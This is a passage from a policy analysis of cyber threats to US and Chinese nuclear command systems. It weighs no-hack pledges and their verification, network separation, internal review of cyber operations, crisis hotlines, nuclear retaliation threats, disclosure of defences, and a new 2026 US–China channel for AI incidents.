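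The Chinese experts generally welcomed such pledges, but most of the Americans found them unwise or impractical. The Americans assumed that China would start any war and did not want to give up ways of limiting how far China could escalate it. They also doubted that China would keep its word. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and Americans have since accused China of breaking that promise.

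Verification is even harder. Satellites can count missile silos, but an inspector checking a nuclear network for foreign code would need the same access a spy wants, and could still miss code that was there. Inspecting the other side's hacking agencies would expose their tools and their targets in other countries.

The best reply to the objection that other states can't verify a pledge is that it still restrains a state's own agencies. It gives lawyers and commanders grounds to refuse an operation, and an agency that wants an exception has to ask a senior official. It also makes intentions clearer, because both sides know which intrusions the other regards as especially dangerous.

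Each state can also look for violations in its own network, without inspecting anyone else's. If it has a 30% chance of detecting any one intrusion, it has an 83% chance of detecting at least one of five. It would therefore probably discover a large spying programme, though it could easily miss one careful operation and might blame the wrong country.

This reply is convincing for spying and accidents, but it does not address a leader who has decided on war. A state should therefore not relax any of its protections in return for a pledge.

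A pledge that works might also make leaders react more violently to the alarms that remain. In the crisis example above, spies would carry out 90 of the 100 intrusions, and 27 of those 90 would leave code that looks like preparation for an attack. A pledge that stopped nine-tenths of the spying and none of the attackers would cut those 27 false alarms to about three, but the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 25% to 77%. For that reason, the version with reporting and withdrawal looks best, even though reporting an intrusion reveals to the intruder that the victim has found it.

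The American objection is strongest for dual-use systems, where a pledge would rule out some useful attacks in a conventional war. It is weaker for systems that serve only nuclear forces, because a cyberattack on them is unlikely to prevent retaliation reliably. A pledge limited to nuclear-only systems would require the United States to give up less, but it would protect less as more systems become dual-use.

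### Separating networks or spreading them out

Completely separating nuclear from conventional command systems would remove the motive for attacking nuclear command in a conventional war. Acton considers this impractical, partly because the United States would have to pay for two command systems. Some missiles can also carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and a warning satellite can't detect which kind is coming.

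He prefers to put 20 or 30 small warning sensors on satellites that do other jobs, as the United States did with a communications system during the Cold War. Losing three sensors would remove a tenth of a 30-sensor system, whereas losing three large satellites would remove half of a system of six. The small sensors would be less capable, though, and an enemy might still attack the host satellites for unrelated reasons, so spreading the sensors out would reduce the harm from each attack but not the likelihood of attacks.

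Separating nuclear from conventional communications is probably more practical than separating the warning systems, because an order to a submarine does not depend on what an incoming missile is carrying. A state could reserve at least one simple channel for nuclear orders and accept that the others serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

### Approving one's own operations

A government can tighten control over its own hackers without a treaty and without telling anyone. Levite and colleagues recommend five kinds of review before a cyber operation:

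- how foreign governments and the public at home would react if they discovered it
- whether the tool would work as intended, spread, or be turned against its makers
- whether the chain of command controls the operation throughout
- what intelligence the state would lose if the victim found it
- whether the operation is legal

They also suggest that any deliberate attack on nuclear command should need approval from the leader who would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. This rule is sensible, but it works only if someone recognises that an operation falls under it. The people who plan cyber operations often know little about nuclear command, and the rival keeps its system secret. A team that breaks into a power company may not know that the company supplies a missile base. Review teams should therefore include nuclear specialists and treat warning systems, military satellites and their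 power supplies as nuclear unless they have good evidence otherwise.

Agencies resist stricter review because it slows operations down. In 2018 a presidential directive reportedly made it easier to approve American cyber operations that fall short of the use of force. American experts worry that Chinese leaders don't supervise their hackers closely. The two governments could describe their approval procedures to each other without revealing any operations.

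### A hotline that works under attack

Guilty and innocent governments would both deny an attack, so a denial alone is weak evidence. An action that an attacker would be reluctant to take is more convincing. If the owner of a stray AI agent shuts it down within minutes and hands over its logs, the owner gives up access that a state preparing a first strike would want to keep.

The people who answer a crisis hotline must have the authority to stop an operation, and the hotline must not depend on the networks under attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK project aims to build a resilient global communications system for preventing or limiting conflict. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the same institute, argues that the United States and China need "a habit of talking" before an emergency.

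The United States and China already have a hotline between their defence ministries, which Levite and colleagues considered suitable for cyber incidents involving nuclear command. But BOL News reports that experts have questioned how well the existing military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis. Earlier talks, held through a cyber working group set up in 2013, ended after the United States indicted five Chinese officers.

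Hotlines help most when a state can ride out an attack, because it then has time to ask a question and check the answer. Even a perfect hotline would be of little use to a state with only five minutes before it must launch on warning.

### Threatening nuclear retaliation

The 2018 US *Nuclear Posture Review* said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons if an adversary attacked its nuclear "command and control, or warning and attack assessment capabilities" by non-nuclear means. Acton believes that no earlier American policy had made this threat explicitly.

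He considers it disproportionate. Destroying a satellite would almost certainly kill nobody, while even a limited nuclear reply could start a war that killed tens of millions of people. Rivals might therefore assume that the president was bluffing and attack anyway. The president would then have to start a nuclear war or cast doubt on other American nuclear threats.

The threat of a nuclear response may still deter attacks, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening. Acton accepts that the threat would make some sense for a system with no conventional role, since an enemy would have little reason to attack such a system except to prepare for nuclear war. Entanglement makes the threat riskier for dual-use systems, which an enemy might attack only to weaken conventional forces. The threat also gives rivals another reason to break into American nuclear networks, to look for signs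 that the United States is about to strike first.

In his later essay, Acton suggests that less aggressive language could do more good. The United States could explain which attacks it might mistake for the start of a nuclear war and ask rivals to avoid them, without promising a nuclear response.

### How much hardening to reveal

A Chinese participant in the Carnegie study said China would see measures meant to offset or reduce the other side's nuclear capability as a threat. The same participant encouraged isolation, safer supply chains and backups, which protect a state's own system. These are also the easiest measures to disclose.

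A useful test is whether a protection would still work if the rival knew about it. Separate routes, two-person rules and secret keys pass. An obsolete component that is safe only because nobody outside has seen its design does not. Information falls roughly into three groups:

- **Tell everyone:** the broad facts that deter an attack, such as the existence of separate routes, and the rule that only the top leadership can approve an attack on a rival's nuclear command.
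- **Tell rivals privately:** which kinds of intrusion would cause most alarm, who answers the hotline, and how the state reviews its own cyber operations.
- **Tell nobody outside:** network maps, suppliers, software versions, unrepaired flaws, red-team results, and how quickly staff detect an intruder.

Lists of protected systems are risky because they show an attacker where to look, and a partial list may imply that anything left off is a legitimate target. A general description such as "early-warning satellites and the links to them" reveals much less.

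Chinese experts have traditionally argued that secrecy helps the weaker side, because a stronger rival can't be sure what it faces. Some participants in the study worried instead that secrecy might embolden the stronger side. Both could be right, depending on what is kept secret. China gains from uncertainty about where its launchers are, but not from American doubts about whether those launchers would receive an order.

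### The US–Chinese incident channel

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangements include no enforcement or verification. She therefore sees them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make misunderstandings less likely, rather than arms control.

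In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the channel would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes found that by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what should happen after an alert. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents.

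Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese state news agency's account was more general, quoting Xi on keeping AI under human control. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how this would work. Neither government appears to have announced that the separate round of AI talks due in November took place.

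None of the public statements lists nuclear command as a topic. Trade officials led the dialogue at first, and they are unlikely to have the clearances or authority to discuss nuclear command. The two militaries met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, but China's defence ministry mentioned only maritime and air security, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). The governments may have discussed nuclear command in private.

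The channel could still help with nuclear command if its definition of an incident is broad enough. Sisson told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders. That would require a military officer on duty at each end day and night, and an agreement that an agent found in a nuclear network counts as an incident no matter who sent it.
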